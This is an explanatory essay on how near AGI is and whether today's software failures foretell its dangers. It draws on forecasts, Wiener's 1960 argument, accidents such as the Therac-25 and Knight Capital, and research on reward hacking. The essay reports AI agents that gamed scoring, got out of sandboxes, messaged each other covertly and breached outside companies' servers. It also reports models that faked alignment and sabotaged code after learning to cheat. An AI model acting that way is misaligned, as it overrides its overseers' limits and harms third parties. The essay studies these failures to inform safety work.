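# Is artificial general intelligence near enough to make today's computing failures an urgent danger?

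## What is being asked, and on what argument does it rest?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that would match or exceed skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind aim to build one. Far less capable computers already do things their makers did not intend. A spam filter discards a job offer, or a trading program keeps selling as its own sales push the price down. Usually somebody notices and fixes the fault after losing some time or money. The question is whether AGI is near enough that people should already treat the same kinds of failure, in far more capable machines, as an urgent danger.

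Informed people disagree sharply about how near the danger is. In *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026), Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or topples a government. The magazine called fears on that schedule an outlier. It reported that even the people most worried about such risks usually guessed a few years, and that many of their premises remained "hotly contested". The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI abilities far below those the influential forecasts project.

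### The argument in five premises

The case for urgency goes like this:

1. Computing systems today do things their designers did not intend.
2. The same kinds of failure would persist in AGI, and would do far more harm there.
3. AGI has a real chance of arriving within a few decades, perhaps within years.
4. Work begun now reduces the harm more than the same work begun later.
5. That work costs less than what it protects.

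If all five hold, people should treat catastrophic failure modes as near-term concerns.

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, described by its cause. If a bank's program pays an invoice twice whenever a confirmation arrives late, that is a failure mode, while a single double payment is an incident. An engineer can ask whether the next program will share the failure mode. Catastrophic means causing mass death or a lasting loss of human control, so a crash that costs billions before the market recovers does not count. The work in premises 4 and 5 is mainly alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend.

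AGI has competing definitions, and forecast dates depend on which one is used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) instead used "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can accomplish every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers.

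Shorter arguments for the same conclusion exist, such as *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, which the philosopher Richard Y Chappell published in January 2026. Chappell (2026) argues that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, within five years. Since nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it, he concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precaution. A commenter under the post, fergusq, replied that the true chance is far below 1%. He added that even if he granted the 1%, he would still reject the conclusion, because nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist, and because plenty of money and people already go to the problem. This second objection is why premises 4 and 5 must be stated explicitly, since a credible danger does not by itself show that anyone can do something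 useful about it yet.

Longer arguments often begin elsewhere. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the usual case for existential risk before criticising it. That case opens with the claim that superhuman AI systems would probably be "goal-directed", partly because such behaviour is economically valuable. The five premises begin instead with failures that people can observe in existing machines, which makes the start of the argument easier to check. But the argument then depends heavily on premise 2, because a fault in a present-day program is a warning about AGI only if the cause of the fault carries over.

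### Wiener's version of 1960

The worry is older than almost all of the technology. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, raised it at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* published his lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener (1960) attacked the comfortable belief of the time that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course.

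Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives each feature of a position (pieces won and lost, command of the board, mobility) a fixed weight, calculates a total for every legal move and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games. It works out which weights would have best fitted the won games rather than the lost ones, then plays on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, such programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. They still played the endgame clumsily because they used one strategy at every stage of the game.

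The programmer in this story wrote the rule for learning but did not choose the weights, and so no longer follows the steps the machine takes to pick its moves. People might eventually reconstruct those steps, but Wiener worried that a machine works so much faster than a person that it may have finished by then. Human control depends on feedback, because people act, see what happened, and correct. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. An off switch is little help if the operator does not know when to use it.

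Wiener gave two examples that differ mainly in their stakes. In one, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the other, a government uses a learning machine to decide when to launch its missiles. Nobody can train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it has to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Both failures happen because a measure stands in for a purpose and does not match it. Other people recover from the factory owner's loss, but the country suffers a catastrophe in the strict sense. Wiener concluded that where people cannot interrupt a machine in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose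 which we really desire".

This evidence is uneven. The checkers programs were real, and they showed that a machine can outplay its maker inside a narrow game. The factory and the missile machine were thought experiments, which Wiener backed with fables about magic that follows instructions too literally, such as the sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Friends of his expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a forecast of his own and thought that the brain would stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time. His argument requires speed, a badly stated purpose and control over something that matters, but not AGI. It supports premises 1 and 2 and leaves the other three open. A sceptic can fairly add that more than sixty years have passed without the disaster he described, though this counts against a predicted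 date, which he deliberately did not give.

### How to read a timeline

In debates about AI, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz listed on his blog, thezvi, several milestones that people mix up, including the first system with a given ability, the first large effect on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives separate dates for an AI that can take over AI research and one that beats top experts at all white-collar work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes the day a capability exists in some laboratory, the day people use it widely, and the day it measurably changes society. A computer scientist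 who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

People usually shorten a timeline to its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Much goes missing in the shortening. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, spreads her belief about AGI like this:

| Period | Chance that AGI first arrives in it | Chance that it has arrived by the end of it |
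|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 10% |
| 2031–2035 | 14% | 24% |
| 2036–2040 | 13% | 37% |
| 2041–2045 | 13% | 50% |
| 2046–2060 | 20% | 70% |
| 2061–2100 | 18% | 88% |
| After 2100, or never | 12% | – |

The forecaster's median date for AGI is 2045, which a newspaper would report as "AGI around 2045". She also gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the four years to 2030. These estimates are consistent because a median only splits the probability in half and doesn't determine how the earlier half is spread. Another forecaster could have the same median but give AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030. The two forecasts would look identical in a headline, even though they differ by a factor of ten on the period when today's decisions matter most.

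A few years without AGI would not refute her forecast either. If AGI has not arrived by the start of 2031, she removes the first row and divides the others by 0.9 so that they again add up to 100%. Her probability for 2031–2035 rises from 14% to nearly 16%, and her median moves back to about 2049, although she has learned only that AGI did not come early.

Real forecasts follow the same pattern. The 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, which was then only about four years away.

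Some medians are also conditional. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The unconditional chances are therefore about 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), though these figures are rough because medians taken across a panel do not combine exactly. The unconditional median falls in the later 2050s, some years after the 2050 date that a headline would report. Even so, a 20% chance by 2039 is too high to read the forecast as "not before 2050".

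### Two senses of "near-term"

"Near-term concern" can mean that the harm will come soon, or that the work to prevent it has to start soon. Often the work has to start long before the harm would come. For a woman of 30, poverty in old age is some forty years away. But a pound she saves now, growing at 4% a year after inflation, will be worth about £4.80 when she is 70, while a pound she saves at 60 will be worth about £1.48 by then. Her pension is therefore a near-term concern only in the second sense.

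A city that needs fifteen years to build a flood barrier can wait until the early 2040s to start if it knows that dangerous tides will begin in 2060. If the tides might come in any winter from now on, waiting is risky, and the risk grows with the barrier's lead time, which is the calendar time needed before it is ready to use. A city that needed only sandbags could wait for the forecast. The invented forecaster is similarly uncertain about when AGI will arrive. Even with a median of 2045, she would give it about a 27% chance of arriving before the end of a ten-year piece of alignment work that began at the start of 2027.

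In the conclusion of the five-premise argument, "urgent" means that the work is due now. The conclusion does not require AGI to arrive next year, and much public disagreement comes from missing this. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) describes a typical case. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had done most to publicise the danger of superintelligence, by citing survey data as evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume that superintelligence was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone read Etzioni's disagreement with Bostrom as being about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem at that time.

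They also found that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to refer to four separate things: how advanced the AI is, how soon it affects society, how certain the effects are and how extreme they are. A catastrophic failure of AGI would involve advanced systems and extreme effects, and nobody understands it well. People therefore tend to call it "long-term" however soon it might happen, and those who sort problems this way can put it off without asking when the work has to begin.

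Planners in other fields prepare for events without agreeing on when they will happen. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence staffs prepare for contingencies whose likelihood they still dispute, so long as these are plausible, consequential and demanding to prepare for. The comparison only partly supports the case for urgency, because a defence staff knows roughly what an invasion looks like and which preparations help. The AI researcher Andrew Ng doubted that anyone had comparable knowledge about advanced AI when he compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody had yet set foot. If he was right, premise 4 is doubtful however soon AGI arrives.

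### What would settle each premise

Hardly anyone denies premise 1 as stated, but it leaves open which of today's failures have causes that an AGI would share and which are bugs confined to a particular program. Premise 2 depends on whether the shared failures grow worse or milder as systems become more capable. Three kinds of evidence bear on premise 3: forecasts and their past accuracy, the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Premise 3 also gives no probability for "a real chance", so someone has to work out how likely AGI must be before the work becomes urgent. Premise 4 fails if researchers could do the same alignment work as well or better once AGI is closer. Premise 5 depends on what society would lose by acting early if AGI is far off, or if it arrives and then spreads slowly.

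## Which of today's computing failures matter for AGI?

Premise 2 depends on failures whose causes an AGI could share. Investigators have documented four accidents in enough detail to reveal such causes. All four involved conventional software that people wrote line by line.

### Four accidents in written software

**Missing safeguards.** The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses, some of them fatal, that the eleven machines in use gave between June 1985 and January 1987. The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. The X-ray setting needed about 100 times the beam current because a filter absorbed much of the beam, and without the filter a beam that strong was extremely dangerous. Older machines had mechanical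 interlocks and separate circuits that kept the beam off when parts were in the wrong place. AECL left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She quickly corrected the letter and started the treatment. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the program could miss a correction made in that time. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain, and a dose far below the prescribed one. Operators constantly saw harmless error messages, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when the prescribed dose was 180. The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers told the hospital that the machine could not overdose anyone. Three weeks after the accident, the same kind of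 quick correction led to an overdose that killed a second patient.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, students practising on one sometimes blew its fuses three times a week by editing in unusual ways. Leveson and Turner described the bug as a nuisance there, because independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. Since the same bug killed people on the Therac-25, the two machines come close to a controlled comparison.

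**An assumption carried into new conditions.** The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its maiden flight on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the loss to software that engineers had carried over from Ariane 4. The unit that measured the rocket's position and motion ran an alignment routine that was useful only before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running into the flight so that ground crews could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

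Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than its predecessor. The routine tried to store a number related to that speed in a 16-bit format, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. Engineers had earlier identified seven variables that might cause such an error. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they believed it had physical limits or a wide safety margin. The unit shut down after the error, as its specification required. Its backup ran identical software and had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then read a diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

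The assumption about speed had been correct for Ariane 4. Nobody tested the unit against the new rocket's flight path, because the project partners had agreed to leave that path out of the unit's specification. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

**Action faster than human correction.** On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, explained the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician had copied new order-routing code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system reused the setting that activated the old code. That code was supposed to stop once it had filled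 a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected it from the function that counted completed shares, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second on average.

Knight's staff could have caught the fault earlier. An internal system sent them 97 automatic e-mails about the error before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff could see the positions growing, but no automatic limit disconnected the router, so technicians had to look for the cause while it kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to fail in the same way. Wiener had feared in 1960 that people would react too slowly to stop a machine in control of missiles, and Knight's staff had the same problem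 with a machine that traded shares.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent the same faulty configuration file to many machines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributed the crashes to a mismatch between the 21 input values the file called for and the 20 the software supplied. The mismatch had gone unnoticed since February because no earlier file had needed the 21st value and the tests had used a placeholder for it that matched anything. When the new file called for that value, the program read past the end of its data and crashed the computer.

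CrowdStrike did not stage the rollout of files of this type. A staged rollout would have confined the fault to a few machines at first. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were still broad because many of the companies using the product ran critical services. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of machines were online.

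An AGI could lack safeguards, meet conditions that its makers never tried, act faster than people can follow and run as thousands of identical copies. These four mechanisms explain how an error could turn into harm, but not what the original error would be. The Therac-25 is a poor guide to that error because coding mistakes contributed to its accidents. Leveson and Turner noted that most computer-related accidents have instead involved faulty requirements, where the program does what somebody specified but the specification leaves something out. In many learned systems, a large part of the specification is a score.

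### What changes when the behaviour is trained

Six days after the crashes, CrowdStrike added the missing check on the number of inputs and could then state that this particular failure would not happen again. Such a repair is possible because a person wrote the faulty instruction, and another person can find and change it.

A current AI model has no corresponding line. Its developers write a training procedure and a way to score the model's behaviour. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programmers could name the feature that each weight in Wiener's checkers program belonged to, but the weights in a large model have no such labels. If the model behaves badly, developers can train it further, watch it more closely or limit what it can reach. They cannot delete the instruction to misbehave, because nobody wrote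 one, and it is hard to tell whether more training has removed the cause or only made its effects rarer.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure a system is trained or tested on without doing what the measure was meant to capture. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a simple case from about a decade earlier. An AI agent learned to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for collecting targets along the course. It kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. The game and the training both ran correctly, but points were a poor measure of racing, just as output was of profit in Wiener's imagined bottle factory.

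Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still clearing obstacles skilfully. The reward had been correct throughout training, because the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But running to the right had always earned the same reward as reaching the coin, so nothing in training favoured one goal over the other.

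A better scoring rule would have fixed the boat's behavior but not the coin agent's, which needed training levels with the coin in different places. The coin case also resembles Ariane 5, where an assumption that held on the old rocket failed on the new one. However, an engineer could have compared the old rocket's specification with the new flight path on paper, whereas the coin agent had no written specification of its goal to compare.

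### The agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were running on several OpenAI models, which OpenAI was testing to see how well they could hack. OpenAI ran them with reduced safeguards on isolated virtual computers and intended each agent to work alone, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Over the following days, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI, its own customers' data was unaffected.

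Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. It attributed most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

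Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, where the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

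OpenAI named reward hacking as "a primary driver" of the agents' behavior, meaning that they were trying to cheat on their tasks by finding solutions elsewhere. Each task required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible.

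According to Wijk and colleagues, however, the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily a search for answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a general method for producing the strings, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. Under both explanations, the agents were pursuing a passing score. They gained no points from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the strings were produced.

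The origin of the habit is less certain. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI said this may have made the model more likely to do similar things in tests. The company also believed that the unauthorised messaging came from training that allowed agents to work in teams. That would resemble goal misgeneralisation, since behaviour that was acceptable in one setting carried over to another where it was not. Neither explanation has been independently tested. The Decoder reported that METR has since asked for outside investigators to establish whether such behaviour traces back to particular training runs.

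Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged limits to their outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, though they said they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. The three investigators could not read all of the more than one thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". Their counts are probably more reliable than their account of motives.

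Other agents also reached real systems that year. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

### Were these just configuration errors?

There is a good case that these were ordinary security failures. OpenAI's supposedly isolated computers shared a service that was connected to the internet. The agents reached Modal's customer through an entry point that the customer had left open to anyone, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Modal's technology chief as saying that the platform's own isolation had held. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*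 (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks. Security engineers are familiar with all of these problems and know how to fix them.

The harm was limited as well, and nobody involved saw malice in it. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Engineers can add that they have dealt with worse failures. AECL eventually fitted the Therac-25 with hardware safeguards. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* (ESA) called for complete tests of the Ariane system with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible, and CrowdStrike now releases its files in stages. On this view, a properly sealed test would have kept the same agents from doing harm, just as blown fuses kept the Therac-20 from harming patients.

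What happened after OpenAI's first repair weakens this case. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the shared service. The security team closed a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI found that by 8 July agents had got back online by a new route and set up another message board. Patching an ordinary bug does not lead the software to find another way to do the same thing. If Knight's technician had copied the new code to the eighth server, the router would have worked properly.

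Some agents also recognised in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. One noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised and "Could be risky", then continued: "Yet goal solution." The configuration errors explain how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them kept trying. The pursuit of a score explains that better, and it does not require malice, since the boat in the racing game had none either.

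The configuration argument is right that better isolation would probably have prevented the break-in, but it is mostly wrong about the cause, because the agents would have been just as ready to cheat. Isolating agents is also harder than building an interlock. The Therac-20's circuits had to catch accidental mistakes, while a barrier around agents pursuing a score has to withstand many copies that search for gaps and share what they find. That search can move faster than the people monitoring it. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers. These systems were well short of AGI. Researchers can test whether more capable systems cheat more often, but a barrier that fails against these agents gives little reason to expect it to hold against stronger ones.

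OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and afterwards delayed some of its training. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. The limited harm in July is not evidence for or against that judgement about the future.

The claim that engineering has learned to handle such failures is also too generous. After the second Therac-25 overdose, AECL changed the switches that sensed the position of the machine's turntable and claimed to have improved safety by at least five orders of magnitude, but four more overdoses followed. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its systems traded on test data, and the SEC found that its response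 was designed to prevent only that exact problem. OpenAI's first repair in July 2026 was similarly narrow. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

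## Do such failures grow worse as systems become more capable?

A type of failure can become rarer and still do more damage, because the total harm also depends on how many actions the system takes, how much each action can affect, and whether anyone can undo the result. Premise 2, which claims that today's kinds of failure would do far more harm in an AGI, could therefore be true even if capable systems fail less often than weak ones.

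### Rate, volume, reach and reversal

Suppose an AI system makes one serious error per million actions. A company that uses it for 10,000 actions a day will see a serious error about once every 100 days. If people around the world use the same system for a billion actions a day, it will make about 1,000 serious errors every day, although its error rate has not changed. To get back to one serious error every 100 days, its makers would have to cut the error rate to one per 100 billion actions.

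If p is the chance that an action goes badly wrong, n is the number of actions a day, and L is the average loss from an error, then the expected harm per day is p × n × L. L depends on how far an error's effects reach and how easily they can be reversed.

Growth in n can outweigh even a large fall in p. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models behind the July break-in. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with each model, using simulated tools, and had an automated monitor look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. At that rate, Astra would draw as many serious flags as Sol if people gave it a little over twice as much work.

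More capable systems have greater reach because they can get into places that weaker ones cannot. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and told several models to take control of part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing $168.

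AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models an easier start than planned. The result therefore doesn't prove that these models could take over a well-run company. It still suggests that an agent that ignores the limits of its task could do more damage with Astra's skills than with Sol's. People can limit a system's reach by giving it less access, and slow adoption would also limit it for a time.

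As the number of actions grows, it matters more whether people can undo errors, because irreversible ones add up. Technicians could restore the computers that CrowdStrike crashed, but nobody could undo the Therac-25's overdoses. If one serious error in 10,000 is irreversible, the company in the example would make an irreversible error about once every 2,700 years at 10,000 actions a day, but about once every ten days at a billion actions a day.

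Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that human institutions have survived their own contradictions partly because events moved slowly enough to leave a margin for error. They expect AGI to remove much of that margin by speeding up events. They support this with reasoning rather than measurements, but Knight Capital's 45-minute failure is a small example of losses mounting before people could find the cause.

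### Why the worst day is worse than the average suggests

If the 1,000 daily errors in the example were independent of one another, their number would vary little from day to day. The standard deviation would be the square root of 1,000, or about 32, and the worst day of a typical year would have about 1,100 errors, which an organisation could plan for.

But copies of one model have the same weights, so a situation that misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. Suppose all the errors come from one shared flaw, which some unusual condition triggers on one day in 1,000. On that day, one action in 1,000 goes badly wrong. The long-run average is still one serious error per million actions, but the system now makes a million serious errors on one day and none on the other 999. If the errors were independent, a day like that would practically never happen.

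A shared flaw is also hard to notice in advance. If the triggering condition has a 0.1% chance of occurring each day, the chance that it doesn't occur in a given year is about 69% (0.999^365), and anyone judging the system on that year's record would find it perfect. The mismatch in CrowdStrike's software similarly stayed hidden for months.

The same problem weakens the common safeguard of having one copy of a model check another's work. Suppose the first copy makes an error in one action out of 1,000 and the checker misses one error in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, only one action in a million goes wrong unnoticed. But if the same cases mislead both copies, the rate stays at one in 1,000. For the same reason, Ariane 5's identical backup unit did not protect the rocket.

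Real models fall between these extremes because their answers are partly random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition helps. They collected 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each question in a set of difficult science problems, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Averaging shrank the random part of the error in proportion to the size of the group, but didn't change the systematic part, which all the answers shared.

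Using a checker from another company may help less than one would hope, since Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Averaging is also possible only when a system can repeat the task, as when a model answers an exam question 32 times. It can't prevent harm from an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a company's records.

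### When a stronger system gets better at the wrong thing

The calculations so far have used a fixed error rate. In 2022, two teams tested whether reward hacking gets worse as systems become better at earning reward.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards for these tasks and scored each agent trained on a flawed reward by the intended one. They made the agents' neural networks between a hundred and ten thousand times larger, depending on the simulation. In some experiments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their information.

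The true reward dropped in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic simulation, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the motorway, slowing the other drivers slightly, while agents with large networks stopped the car before it could merge. Average speed rose because nobody on the motorway had to brake, but the stopped car's passengers were stuck. The smaller agents' behaviour would have given little warning of this.

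The other four flawed rewards caused no such drop. In Riverraid, bigger networks mostly flew better and also earned more of the true reward. Greater ability did harm only where the flaw could be exploited. The researchers chose the flaws and the simulations were small, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often commercial systems would go wrong.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied the same problem in language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking against real people at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used one large reward model as a substitute for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model to score highly on the smaller models. The scores from the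 large model rose at first but fell with more optimisation, even though the scores from the smaller models were still rising.

One of their methods was to have the language model write n answers and keep the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. The true score then followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in the true score, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure). The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls back to zero at d = α/β. The researchers chose the formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it on n up to 60,000.

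This experiment doesn't support a simple claim that capability makes reward hacking worse. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. Its true score peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between the two scores. Better reward models and more data on preferences improved the results, so the quality of the measure mattered more than the size of the model being trained. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both small by current standards.

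Later work has extended the finding but has not settled how it scales. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a similar curve fits training methods that use no separate reward model. It also reports that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which suggests that some kinds of reward hacking become milder as models grow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats accurate laws as a future goal, and nobody can yet use these curves to calculate how an AGI would behave.

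Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) tested whether learning to cheat on a task changes how a model behaves elsewhere. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to behave badly in situations where nobody had trained it to. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage research code in 12% of the runs that tested for this.

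The experiment didn't compare models of different capability, so it can't show that the effect grows with capability. It does show that a small failure can lead to a more dangerous one that looks different. One of the ways the researchers found to prevent this was simply to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Ordinary safety training on conversations worked less well, because the model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it carried out tasks with software tools.

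### More systematic or more random?

Random errors are spread across many days, and repetition can catch some of them, whereas systematic errors can hit every copy of a model at once. It therefore matters which kind becomes more common as models improve, and Hägele and colleagues designed their main experiments to find out.

The researchers divided a model's error into two parts, with error = bias² + variance. Suppose a model answers the same multiple-choice question 30 times. If it picks the same wrong answer each time, its error is all bias. If its answers are scattered across the options, much of its error is variance. They called variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". A value of 0 means the mistakes are completely consistent, and 1 means none are consistent.

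Researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more random the longer a model reasoned and the more actions it took. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more consistent on easy questions but more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a toy experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. Larger models learned what the target was faster than they learned to move towards it reliably.

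Hägele and colleagues therefore expect advanced AI's failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This suggests that a capable model can act strangely without having a hidden plan. It offers less reassurance about harm, because industrial accidents can also kill people.

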